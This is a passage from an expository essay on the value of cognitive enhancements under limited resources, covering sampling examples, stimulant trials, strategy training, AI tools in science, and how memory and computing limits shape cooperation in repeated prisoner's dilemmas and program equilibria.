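V*(r) = max (E[utility of the result] − cost of the thinking), over all the plans that r allows

An enhancement that changes the agent's resources from r to r′ is worth V*(r′) − V*(r), minus the money and time the enhancement takes and the harm from any side effects. Here V*(r) is the best net value the agent can achieve with resources r. The first step is to identify the resource that the enhancement enlarges. The second is to check whether that resource is a bottleneck, meaning that the agent would do better with more of it even if nothing else changed. The last is to compare the agent's best net value before the enhancement with its best net value afterward, once it has re-planned its thinking to suit its new abilities.

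In the sampling example, a correct answer earned 100 points, and each sample was right 70% of the time and deducted 2 points. The agent did best with five samples, netting 73.7 points on average. Suppose the samples are quick, unreliable calculations of something the agent could in principle deduce. A perfect reasoner would know the answer at once and net 100, so no improvement in thinking can be worth more than 26.3 points to this agent on this question.

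| Change | Best number of samples | Chance of being right | Net value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 83.7% | 73.7 | |
| Samples cost 1 instead of 2 | 11 | 92.2% | 81.2 | 7.5 |
| Samples are right 80% of the time | 5 | 94.2% | 84.2 | 10.5 |
| Both | 7 | 96.7% | 89.7 | 16.0 |

Halving the points deducted for each sample is worth 7.5 points only if the agent changes how many samples it takes. If it still takes five, it gains only the 5 points it saves on them. If it takes 25, it nets 73.3, less than it had before the improvement. Better accuracy doesn't require a change here, because five samples is still the best number.

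Habits matter less when the change is small. If each sample lowers the agent's payoff by 1.9 instead of 2, five samples is still best and the agent gains 0.5. For small changes like this, the gain is the saving per sample times the number of samples the agent takes, so an agent that thinks a lot gains more than one that hardly thinks at all.

The agent can also gain without any new resource. If it keeps sampling until one answer leads by three, rather than fixing the number of samples in advance, its net score per question rises by 6.2 points to 79.9. That is nearly as much as it would gain from halving the deduction for sampling. If learning the rule takes time worth 620 points, the agent makes up for that after 100 questions.

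An extra resource can't hurt an agent that can leave it unused, provided the agent plans well and other agents don't react. A laptop qualifies because its owner can close it, but a pill doesn't because nobody can turn off its effects after swallowing it.

### Thresholds, ceilings and bottlenecks

Suppose the agent can remember only a limited number of samples, each still costing 2 points.

| Samples it can remember | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
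|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best net value | 68.0 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

Enough memory for a second sample adds nothing, because a second sample is useless without a third. Room for a third adds 4.4 points, and room for a fifth adds 1.3. Room for more than five adds nothing, because the agent wouldn't take more samples given the penalty for each one.

If the agent has room for exactly five samples, more memory is worth nothing by itself, and halving the cost of a sample is worth 5. The two together are worth 7.5, because the agent can now afford eleven samples and has room for them. Adding the separate values therefore underestimates what the pair is worth. In the earlier table, it overestimates. The separate values of 7.5 and 10.5 add up to 18, but the two improvements together are worth only 16, because cheaper samples and more accurate ones partly substitute for each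 other. Anyone choosing between several enhancements therefore has to value combinations as well as each enhancement alone.

Speed can also have a threshold below which improvements add nothing. An agent that would lose 40 points per sample does better to guess, which earns it 50 on average. Halving the deduction to 20 gains it nothing, because one sample then nets 70 − 20 = 50. Halving it again to 10 raises the net to 60. At lower deductions the returns diminish, because an agent that is usually right has little left to gain. Starting from a deduction of 2, three successive halvings add 7.5, 6.3 and 4.6 points.

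Returns diminish much faster when a problem's difficulty grows exponentially with its size. Someone who can check 140 basic claims with a truth table could check only 150 in the same time on a computer a thousand times faster. With the better 3-SAT methods available before 2026, she could check about 360 on her existing computer, if her beliefs have the form 3-SAT requires. In noughts and crosses, a player who has learned never to lose gains nothing from further improvement, at least against an opponent who plays just as well.

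### Why evolution hasn't already done it

The formula assumes that we know everything an enhancement changes, but for a human brain we usually don't. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why people haven't already evolved to be that way, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Evolution has shaped the brain over a very long time, so if a simple change would make us cleverer with no drawbacks, its absence needs an explanation. If nobody can find one, the change probably has an unnoticed drawback.

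One kind of answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A brain that used more energy could have killed a hunter-gatherer when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries can eat more. Caesarean sections have also relaxed the limit that the birth canal sets on a baby's head size.

Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It works with living tissue and by small steps, so it could hardly have produced a silicon chip. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe point out in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021) that it can also be slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

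The remaining answer is that people want things evolution doesn't select for. Many people want contraceptives, for example, so that they have fewer children. Similarly, someone who values understanding mathematics for its own sake might want to understand more of it than has ever helped anyone raise a family.

Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, doesn't pass the test as easily. If sleep only saved energy, we would need less of it now that food is cheap. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand well, so Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution. Notebooks and computers pass immediately because evolution couldn't have made them.

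A good answer to the challenge shows only that an enhancement could work. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the stimulants methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine might count as adjusting an old trade-off. Our ancestors had to keep noticing movement in the grass, while an office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Experiments are needed to find out whether the drugs help her do this.

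### When more focus or memory makes things worse

People can have too much focus. Suppose a berry picker needs five minutes to walk from one bush to the next, and each bush yields 40 berries in the first minute, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and so on. Counting the walks, she averages 6.7 berries a minute if she leaves each bush after one minute, 8.8 if she stays for three, which is the best she can do, and 7.2 if she stays for six.

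A pill that made people stay longer would help a picker who usually leaves after one minute and harm one who usually leaves after three. Real stimulants sometimes work this way. In 2005 Randall and colleagues found that modafinil improved performance only in participants with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine and asked them to find one word that connects several others. The drug raised the scores of people who normally did badly and lowered those of people who normally did well.

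Improving one ability can also weaken another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria spent years studying Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they changed so much with every expression. Most people remember a few features and forget the rest, which makes a face easier to recognise the next time. One case can't show that perfect memory causes such problems, but there is evidence of a similar trade-off in ordinary people. Those with large working memories do better on many tests, yet they are less likely to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. Missing background speech is useful when reading on a train but harmful when minding children.

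### The reversal test

People may also be too suspicious of enhancement simply because it would change things. Researchers offered two groups of electricity customers in California the same six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

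Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, use this and other experiments to argue that a bias towards the status quo distorts judgements about enhancement. They suggest that anyone who thinks raising some capacity would be bad should also consider lowering it. Most people think lowering human intelligence would be bad. Anyone who thinks raising it would be bad too must believe that its present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of them can be better than the levels on either side, so Bostrom and Ord think such people should explain why they believe the present level is one of those few.

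The evolutionary challenge puts the burden of explanation on those who favour an enhancement, while the reversal test puts it on those who oppose it. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution sometimes gives opponents the explanation they need. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right, because the heart's job hasn't changed. They don't think this is true of intelligence, since food is now plentiful and people need to read, do arithmetic and concentrate for long periods.

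They also consider the objection that an improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. The United States, for example, might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if metric units are better. In reply, they imagine a poison in the water supply that will cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy that can raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back, even though without it people will be just as intelligent as if they had taken the therapy when the water was clean.

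Another objection is that a large enough enhancement might replace a person with someone else, so the benefit wouldn't be hers. The formula assumes that the same agent exists before and after. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. The reply is reasonable for a gradual change, but less so for one that happens overnight and leaves a person with different aims. V*(r) and V*(r′) would then use different utilities, and their difference would no longer measure what the change was worth to her.

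Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. For example, it would mislead if applied to the sampling agent's number of samples. Taking more or fewer than five makes the agent worse off, which would look suspicious under the test, but the agent picked five because it was the best number. Nobody picked the agent's accuracy of 70%, and there is no reason to expect it to be ideal.

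The reversal test is therefore stronger for a plain capacity, such as speed or accuracy, than for a setting that evolution or experience has had a chance to adjust, such as how long to stay at a bush. Bostrom and Ord also assume that the enhancement is medically safe, so their test doesn't show whether a particular drug has side effects.

### Stimulants and the knapsack problem

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested three drugs on people solving a problem that needs systematic thought. Participants saw a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable collection within a knapsack's weight limit. This problem is NP-hard. A simple way to start is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight, but the best solution often leaves some of them out.

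Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In each session they tried eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

The drugs made people work harder. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt after taking methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer after dextroamphetamine. On either drug, they also moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance.

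The extra work didn't help. Participants found the best solution in about half of their attempts, and the drugs made no clear difference. The average value of their knapsacks fell by well under 1% of the best possible value. The value they gained per move fell on all three drugs. Their first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing more at random.

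People who got above-average value from each move on the placebo tended to get below-average value on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Random variation in the scores would weaken a positive correlation but wouldn't make it negative. With only 40 participants, though, the exact figures are uncertain.

The sampling example shows how a drug might do this. Suppose a pill makes the agent feel that each sample takes 1 point off its score when it really takes off 2, and also lowers each sample's accuracy from 70% to 65%. The agent now takes eleven samples instead of five. It is right 85.1% of the time, about as often as before, but it nets only 63.1 points instead of 73.7. It may well believe that the pill is working, because it is thinking harder and its answers are no worse. These numbers are invented,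 but Bowman and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which participants tried harder but less effectively and succeeded about as often. The drugs made them more persistent when they needed to get better at choosing what to try.

The trial tested single doses, at the high end of what doctors prescribe, on one kind of problem. The drugs seem more useful for memorising. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes an analysis of several controlled trials in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but didn't significantly improve attention or the control of thought. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, methylphenidate and amphetamine help healthy people learn, mainly when they are tested some time afterwards. So a stimulant might help a student memorise the bones of the hand but make her worse at planning a delivery route.

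### Teaching people a better strategy

A person may also have enough ability but use it badly. Many courses in decision-making teach logic, probability and expected utility. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, argues that these courses have limited practical value because applying the rules to everyday problems takes far more computation than people can manage. In his analysis of how people choose between gambles, they were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been, so better strategies could improve their choices without any increase in brainpower.

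Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used a computer to find the best strategy for a planning game, then taught it to people. In the game, the player moves a spider through a web in three steps and wins or loses money at each one. The amounts are up to $4 at the first step, up to $8 at the second, and either $24 or $48 at the last. They are hidden, but the player can pay $1 to uncover any one of them before moving.

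Suppose a player has uncovered nothing, so every path is worth zero on average. If she uncovers an amount at the end of a path, there is a one in four chance that it is a gain of $24 and a one in four chance that it is a gain of $48. Otherwise it is a loss, and she can take another path. Uncovering it is therefore worth (24 + 48) / 4 = $18 before the fee. Uncovering an amount on the first step, which is a gain or loss of $2 or $4, is worth only $1.50. So she should start with the ends of the paths, and as soon as she finds $48 she should stop and go there.

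The program taught this by giving feedback on each choice about what to uncover. After a poor choice, it made the player wait and highlighted what she should have uncovered instead. Other players practised with feedback only on where they moved the spider, or with no feedback. Everyone then played without help. Callaway and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0 is the result of picking a path at random and 100 is the best possible result.

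| Feedback during practice | Score | Looked at an end point first | Score on a harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| On what to uncover | 94.4 | 97.7% | 74.6 |
| On where to move | 73.5 | 64.5% | 57.0 |
| None | 77.0 | 66.1% | 57.5 |

The harder task, from a separate experiment, involved planning a flight. It had five steps instead of three, and information cost three times as much. In another experiment, players took the harder test a day after training, and those who had learned what to uncover scored 81.2.

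These are large gains for a short lesson, and Callaway and colleagues traced the entire gain in the first experiment to players looking at the end points first. But the same strategy suited the flight task because its largest gains and losses also came at the end. Someone who used it where the first step matters most would spend her money on the wrong information. Callaway and colleagues had to build a second tutor for a game in which all the steps matter equally, and it also worked better than practice alone. The players learned a rule that suits a certain kind of problem, so its worth to anyone depends on how often she meets such problems.

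Another approach is to change the problem and leave people's strategies alone. Many people put off work because they choose whatever is most pleasant now. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes a to-do list that awards points for each task so that the immediate reward reflects the task's long-term value. A person who looks only at the next reward will then do what a far-sighted planner would do.

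### AI tools and the bottleneck in science

A tool that speeds up part of a job can save at most the time that part takes. Suppose a scientist's research project takes 20 hours of analysis and 20 hours of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 22 hours instead of 40, so she can complete 1.8 times as many projects. Even if the analysis took no time, she could complete only twice as many.

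For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. But many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and many wanted better ways to check what AI produces. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports from the same study that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

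A longer list of hypotheses is still worth something if a scientist can tell which ones are good. Suppose a laboratory can test one hypothesis a month, and the value of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With one hypothesis, the laboratory gets 50 on average. If AI supplies ten and the scientists can pick out the best, the average rises to 91, and with a hundred it rises to 99. If they can't tell the hypotheses apart, the average stays at 50 however many they have. A machine that generates more hypotheses is then worth nothing to them, and they would gain more from better judgement or the capacity to run more tests.

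Similarly, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning is abundant, scientists still have to decide which simulation to run next, before any experiment. A simulation that settles a large branch of later work may deserve priority even if its result has little value by itself, like the first 20 digits of the safe's combination.

Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. If AI saves a scientist an hour on a draft and she spends 40 minutes checking it, she saves 20 minutes overall, so a more reliable tool could be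 worth more to her than a faster one.

Anthropic has estimated how much AI could speed up research, using 207,000 sessions described in its *How scientists use Claude* (2026). A Chinese account of the study, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), gives the main figures. If scientists made full use of today's AI, it could take over 27% to 52% of the working hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%. Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science, the fields that gain most. If AI could do all the tasks, output would rise to 16 times today's level.

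The gap between those figures is large because each hour of work that AI takes over is worth more than the one before. If a scientist's time is the only limit and she hands half of her work to AI, she can do twice as much. Handing over 60% lets her do 2.5 times as much, 80% five times and 90% ten times. But her time isn't always the only limit. A biologist whose cells need a week to grow will still wait a week, no matter how much of the other work AI does.

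## Predicting cooperation from limits on memory and computing

An enhancement can also change how others treat the agent that has it. To predict this, we need to know how limits affect whether agents cooperate. Two perfect reasoners would defect throughout the 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Less able players may cooperate and do much better, but whether they do depends on what they are bad at.

To predict whether agents will cooperate, we find out which limit is shaping their choices, pick a model of that limit, and work out which strategies are stable in the model. We can find the limit by relaxing one at a time and seeing whether behaviour changes. For example, Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, suggest showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If they then play differently, the effort of keeping count was probably affecting their choices.

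| What may limit the agent | How to test for it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Give it a notebook | Finite automata |
| Cost of calculation | Do the calculation for it | Games with a charge for computing |
| Depth of reasoning | Tell it what the other player will do | Level-k reasoning |
| Noise | Offer it the same choice several times | Quantal response |
| Not knowing the other's program | Show it the program | Program equilibrium |

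### Too little memory to count the rounds

A full strategy for 100 rounds specifies a move for every sequence of moves the other player might make, and there are about 10³⁰ such sequences. No real player could store an arbitrary list of that length. In 1981 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed modelling strategies as finite automata, according to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026). A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It remembers only its current state, which determines its move, and that state and the other player's move together determine the next state.

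A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. As before, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The table shows how some strategies do over 100 rounds against a tit-for-tat player.

| Strategy | Points | States needed |
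|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 2 |
| Defect in round 1 only | 298 | 2 |
| Defect in every round | 103 | 1 |
| Defect in rounds 99 and 100 | 299 | 99 |
| Defect in round 100 only | 301 | 100 |

Defecting before round 100 lowers a player's total. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 4 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, and a longer run of defections loses even more. A defection in round 100 can't be punished because no round follows it, so the only strategy that scores more than 300 is to cooperate until round 100 and then defect.

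That strategy takes 100 states. The other player cooperates in every round until the end, so the machine's input never changes. If the machine entered the same state twice during the first 99 rounds, it would repeat the same loop of cooperating states and never defect. It therefore needs 99 different cooperating states and one that defects.

If both players' machines have between 2 and 99 states, neither player can improve on tit-for-tat by changing only their own machine, so mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium. This cooperation is possible because the machines have too few states to count to 100. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the players won't necessarily cooperate.

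Two players can cooperate in nearly every round even if only one of them has limited memory. Suppose Ann has unlimited memory and Bob has at most 98 states. Ann plays tit-for-tat but defects in round 100, the last round. If Bob always cooperates, Ann gets 301 points and he gets 297. He would get 299 by defecting in rounds 99 and 100, but he would need 99 states to do it.

The exact limit depends on the payoffs. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the range for N rounds as 2 to N − 1 states, which is right for the payoffs here but not for every prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for defecting alone is 5, a machine with 50 states can cooperate for 49 rounds, defect in round 50, and start again. In round 51 it cooperates while tit-for-tat punishes it, and in round 100 it defects again. It gets 5 twice, 0 once and 3 in the other 97 rounds, a total of 301,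 compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium only if the players have at most 49 states.

### Memory that is busy with something else

Counting to 100 takes only seven bits of memory, so a limit of 99 states can't explain why people or computers cooperate. But Abraham Neyman, of the Hebrew University, proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that much larger machines can cooperate too. For any whole number k and a long enough game of n rounds, if both players have between n^(1/k) and nᵏ states, some equilibrium gives each player an average within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 10, the players can have up to n¹⁰ states, far more than they need to count the rounds, and still average about 2.9 or more.

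They manage this by filling up each other's memory. The course slides *Rationality and Complexity* outline a version that the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published in 1994. Each player opens with a random string of moves, which serves as its business card. The players then even out any difference in score this caused. After that they cooperate, but periodically stop to play back the two cards in combination. If either player makes a mistake, the other defects for the rest of the game.

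Suppose a card has ten moves, so there are 1,024 possible cards. A player needs 1,024 states to remember which card it saw, and about 100 times as many to also count 100 rounds. A player with 50,000 states could remember the card or count the rounds, but not both. It remembers the card, because it would lose far more by forgetting it than it could gain by defecting in the last round.

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* proves a more general version of a theorem that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had stated for a special case. As the game gets longer, the players can come close to any possible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them at least 1, which is what a player can guarantee by defecting. The theorem requires only that the smaller machine's number of states keeps growing, but more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The other machine can be any size.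 Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that players can also cooperate if they are limited-size Turing machines, a standard model of general-purpose computers.

Cooperation does collapse when the players have enough memory. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that in a game of n rounds, if both players have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. For 100 rounds, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states, one for every sequence of moves the other player could make before the last round.

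These theorems show that limited players can cooperate, but they hardly help predict whether they will. Halpern and Pass object that the strategies are too complicated to explain why people cooperate, and it is hard to imagine two people exchanging random cards to distract each other. The theorems may be more useful to designers. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses software agents that find partners by telling one another whom they have met. An agent gains little by remembering for the others' benefit, though all of them gain if everyone does. The paper suggests that designers could use the agents' computational limits to keep them cooperating.

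### When each state has a price

So far, players have had a limit on states but no reason to use fewer than it allows. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (2021) describes players who prefer to use fewer. They repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, and each wants the highest possible average payoff. If two machines earn the same average, a player prefers the one with fewer states.

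Even this slight preference makes mutual tit-for-tat unstable. A one-state machine that always cooperates also averages 3 against tit-for-tat, so each player would drop the state that punishes defection. But once one player can't punish, the other gains by defecting. The same problem arises with any threat that a player never carries out, because the player can drop the state that holds it without lowering their payoff.

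Players can avoid this by carrying out the threat once at the start. In Rubinstein's example, both machines begin by defecting, and each starts to cooperate only after the other has defected. If the other defects later, the machine returns to its opening state. Both average 3, because one bad round doesn't change the average over an endless game. Neither player can switch to a machine with fewer states without lowering their average. Against this opponent, a one-state machine that always defects would average 2.5, and one that always cooperates would get 0 because the opponent would never leave its opening state.

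In an earlier, 1986 version of the model, Rubinstein assumed that players eventually drop any state they have stopped using. They then drop the opening state too, which makes lasting mutual cooperation impossible. The players either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other, with an average payoff of 2 if they alternate.

In 1988 Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu worked out which averages are possible when players may keep such states. Either both players get the same amount, between 1 and 3, or their averages add up to 4. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, showed that this result depends on assuming that a player would build an enormous machine to gain one more cent and that nobody picks a machine at random. When they charged a small amount for every state and allowed random choice, the players could reach any possible pair of averages in which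 both were above 1, such as 2.5 and 2. A huge machine could still learn the weak points of an opponent's randomly chosen machine, but it would cost more than it gained.

Halpern and Pass reach a different conclusion about tit-for-tat because they measure memory differently. Their machines receive the other player's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory and dropping its punishment saves none. Counting rounds does need memory. In the 100-round game, knowing when round 100 has arrived is worth 1 point. If each player loses more than 1 point for using the memory to count, tit-for-tat is the best reply to itself. A player could defect at random instead of counting, but would be at least as likely to start defecting in round 99 as in round 100, and starting in round 99 loses at least as many points as starting in round 100 gains.

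Cooperation is easier to sustain in longer games if later points are worth less. In Halpern and Pass's example, a player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, −3 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, mutual cooperation for 100 rounds is worth about 57 points to each player. Defecting in the last round adds 0.012 points, compared with 1.2 in a ten-round game. A small penalty for counting rounds could therefore sustain cooperation in the long game but not in the short one.

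### When there is no equilibrium

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium assumes that choosing at random takes no effort. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for $1 and find it slightly tiring to randomise. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well on average as a random one and takes less effort, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if one always plays rock, the other should play paper, the first should then switch to scissors, and so on. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if randomising takes only a tiny amount of effort.

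The problem can remain even without a direct penalty for randomising. If players can toss a coin up to 10,000 times, they still can't give each move a probability of exactly one third, because the 2^10,000 equally likely outcomes can't be split into three equal groups. They can come extremely close, so in practice they can reach an approximate equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty and the game meets some modest technical conditions.

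People randomise badly. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch the side they serve to more often than they would by chance. Halpern and Pass point out that this switching can be part of an equilibrium if a receiver who tried to find the pattern would lose concentration. The server then only has to be random enough that the pattern isn't worth looking for.

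A best reply may also exist in theory but be impossible to compute. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) shows that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where later rounds count for less, some programs have no best reply that any program could carry out.

As with resource-rational models of the mind, researchers have to measure the effort involved separately. Halpern and Pass concede that almost any strategy can be an equilibrium if we assume that switching away from it takes enough effort, but they argue that people do stick with strategies they know to be poor because changing is a nuisance.

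### How many steps a player thinks ahead

Level-k models describe players who can count the rounds but can't reason back very far from the last one. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the other player's reasoning. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose a level-0 player plays tit-for-tat in the 100-round game. A level-1 player defects only in round 100. A level-2 player expects this and defects in rounds 99 and 100, and each higher level starts defecting one round earlier. Two level-2 players therefore cooperate for 98 rounds and finish with 296 points each. Players would have to reach level 100 to defect from the start.

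The prediction depends heavily on how level-0 players behave. Most researchers assume that they choose at random. Random moves don't respond to what the other player does, so a level-1 player has no reason to cooperate, and players at every level from 1 upwards defect in all 100 rounds.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, note that models have predicted people's choices much better with a more sophisticated level 0, the rule that is supposed to involve no strategic reasoning. But a modeller could hide strategic reasoning inside such a rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown propose calling a rule strategic only if it responds to the other player's payoffs and shows some concern for the player's own. By that definition, tit-for-tat is a fair choice for level 0, because it copies the other player's last move and ignores payoffs.

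### Noisy choices

People also make mistakes, and they make fewer when mistakes are expensive. The usual formula for this is

P(a) = e^(λ × EU(a)) / Σ e^(λ × EU(b)), where the sum covers every available action b.

Here EU is the expected utility of an action, and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. If λ is 0, she picks at random. As λ grows, she comes closer to always picking the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose this way, and each responds to the actual probabilities of the other's actions, including mistakes.

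In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If λ is 1, each player therefore cooperates with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If λ is 3, the probability is 5%.

The model makes a more surprising prediction when the players want opposite things. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose left or right. Ann gets 4 if both choose left and 1 if both choose right. Bob gets 1 if they choose differently. All other payoffs are 0. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann chooses left only half the time, although left can give her four times as much, because Bob would exploit any other habit. Bob chooses left 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, Ann chooses left 72% of the time and Bob 39%. Ann chooses left more often because of its larger payoff, and Bob sometimes chooses left even though right would be better for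 him, because his choices are noisy too.

Noise also makes tit-for-tat fragile. If two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 1% of the time, they have a 13% chance of playing 100 rounds without a mistake. After one mistake they take turns defecting, and their payoff averages 2 until another mistake breaks the pattern. In a very long game they spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, so their average payoff is also 2. An equilibrium that holds for machines with little memory may therefore work badly for machines that also make errors.

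### Predicting what people choose

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested such models on a much wider range of games than earlier researchers had. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people. Each person played 20 different games, with a new partner every time and no feedback between games, so the data show how people play a game they haven't seen before.

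The researchers also trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option. They scored each model on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for matching the network.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
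| The same, with depth of reasoning varying too | 97% |

A score of 97% means that the model comes 97% of the way from random guessing to the network's accuracy, not that it predicts 97% of choices. Still, the gap between 24% and 82% is large, and one step of reasoning with some noise accounts for most of what the network can predict. The last two models use a neural network to set the noise for each game, and the gap between 82% and 96% shows that people are more erratic in some games than in others. Variation in how well they respond to what they expect the other player to do matters more than variation in how well they judge the other player.

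Zhu and colleagues then looked for the features that make a game hard. These include how many steps of reasoning it takes to find the equilibrium, how difficult the trade-offs between options are, how large and spread out the payoffs are, and how unequal they are between the players. They combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer over games with a higher index and felt less sure of their choices. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index explains a small part of the variation in time and confidence.

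The study doesn't show what happens when people play the same game repeatedly and learn. It also leaves out games like Ann and Bob's, in which no pair of fixed choices is stable. But a noisy level-1 or level-2 player is a far better starting point than a Nash equilibrium for predicting how people play a simple game the first time.

### Players that can read each other's programs

Computer programs, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they will decide. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems whose code is public. Each has $10,000 to give away, and values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate,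 it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the funds play it only once.

Suppose each fund's owner submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One simple program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both programs cooperate. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and does worse. The pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, though others had described similar programs in the 1980s.

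This equilibrium breaks very easily. If one programmer adds a comment to the code, or writes it in a different language, the programs no longer match and both defect.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them at first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

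The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, which earlier led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. Their code guarantees that if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p is true. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a short proof, then p," where "short" means well under k characters.

1. Suppose S has a short proof. By checking it line by line, we can write a second proof, not much longer, that S has a short proof. Combining this fact with S gives p. So p has a proof of at most k characters.
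2. The FairBots would find that proof and cooperate, so p is true.
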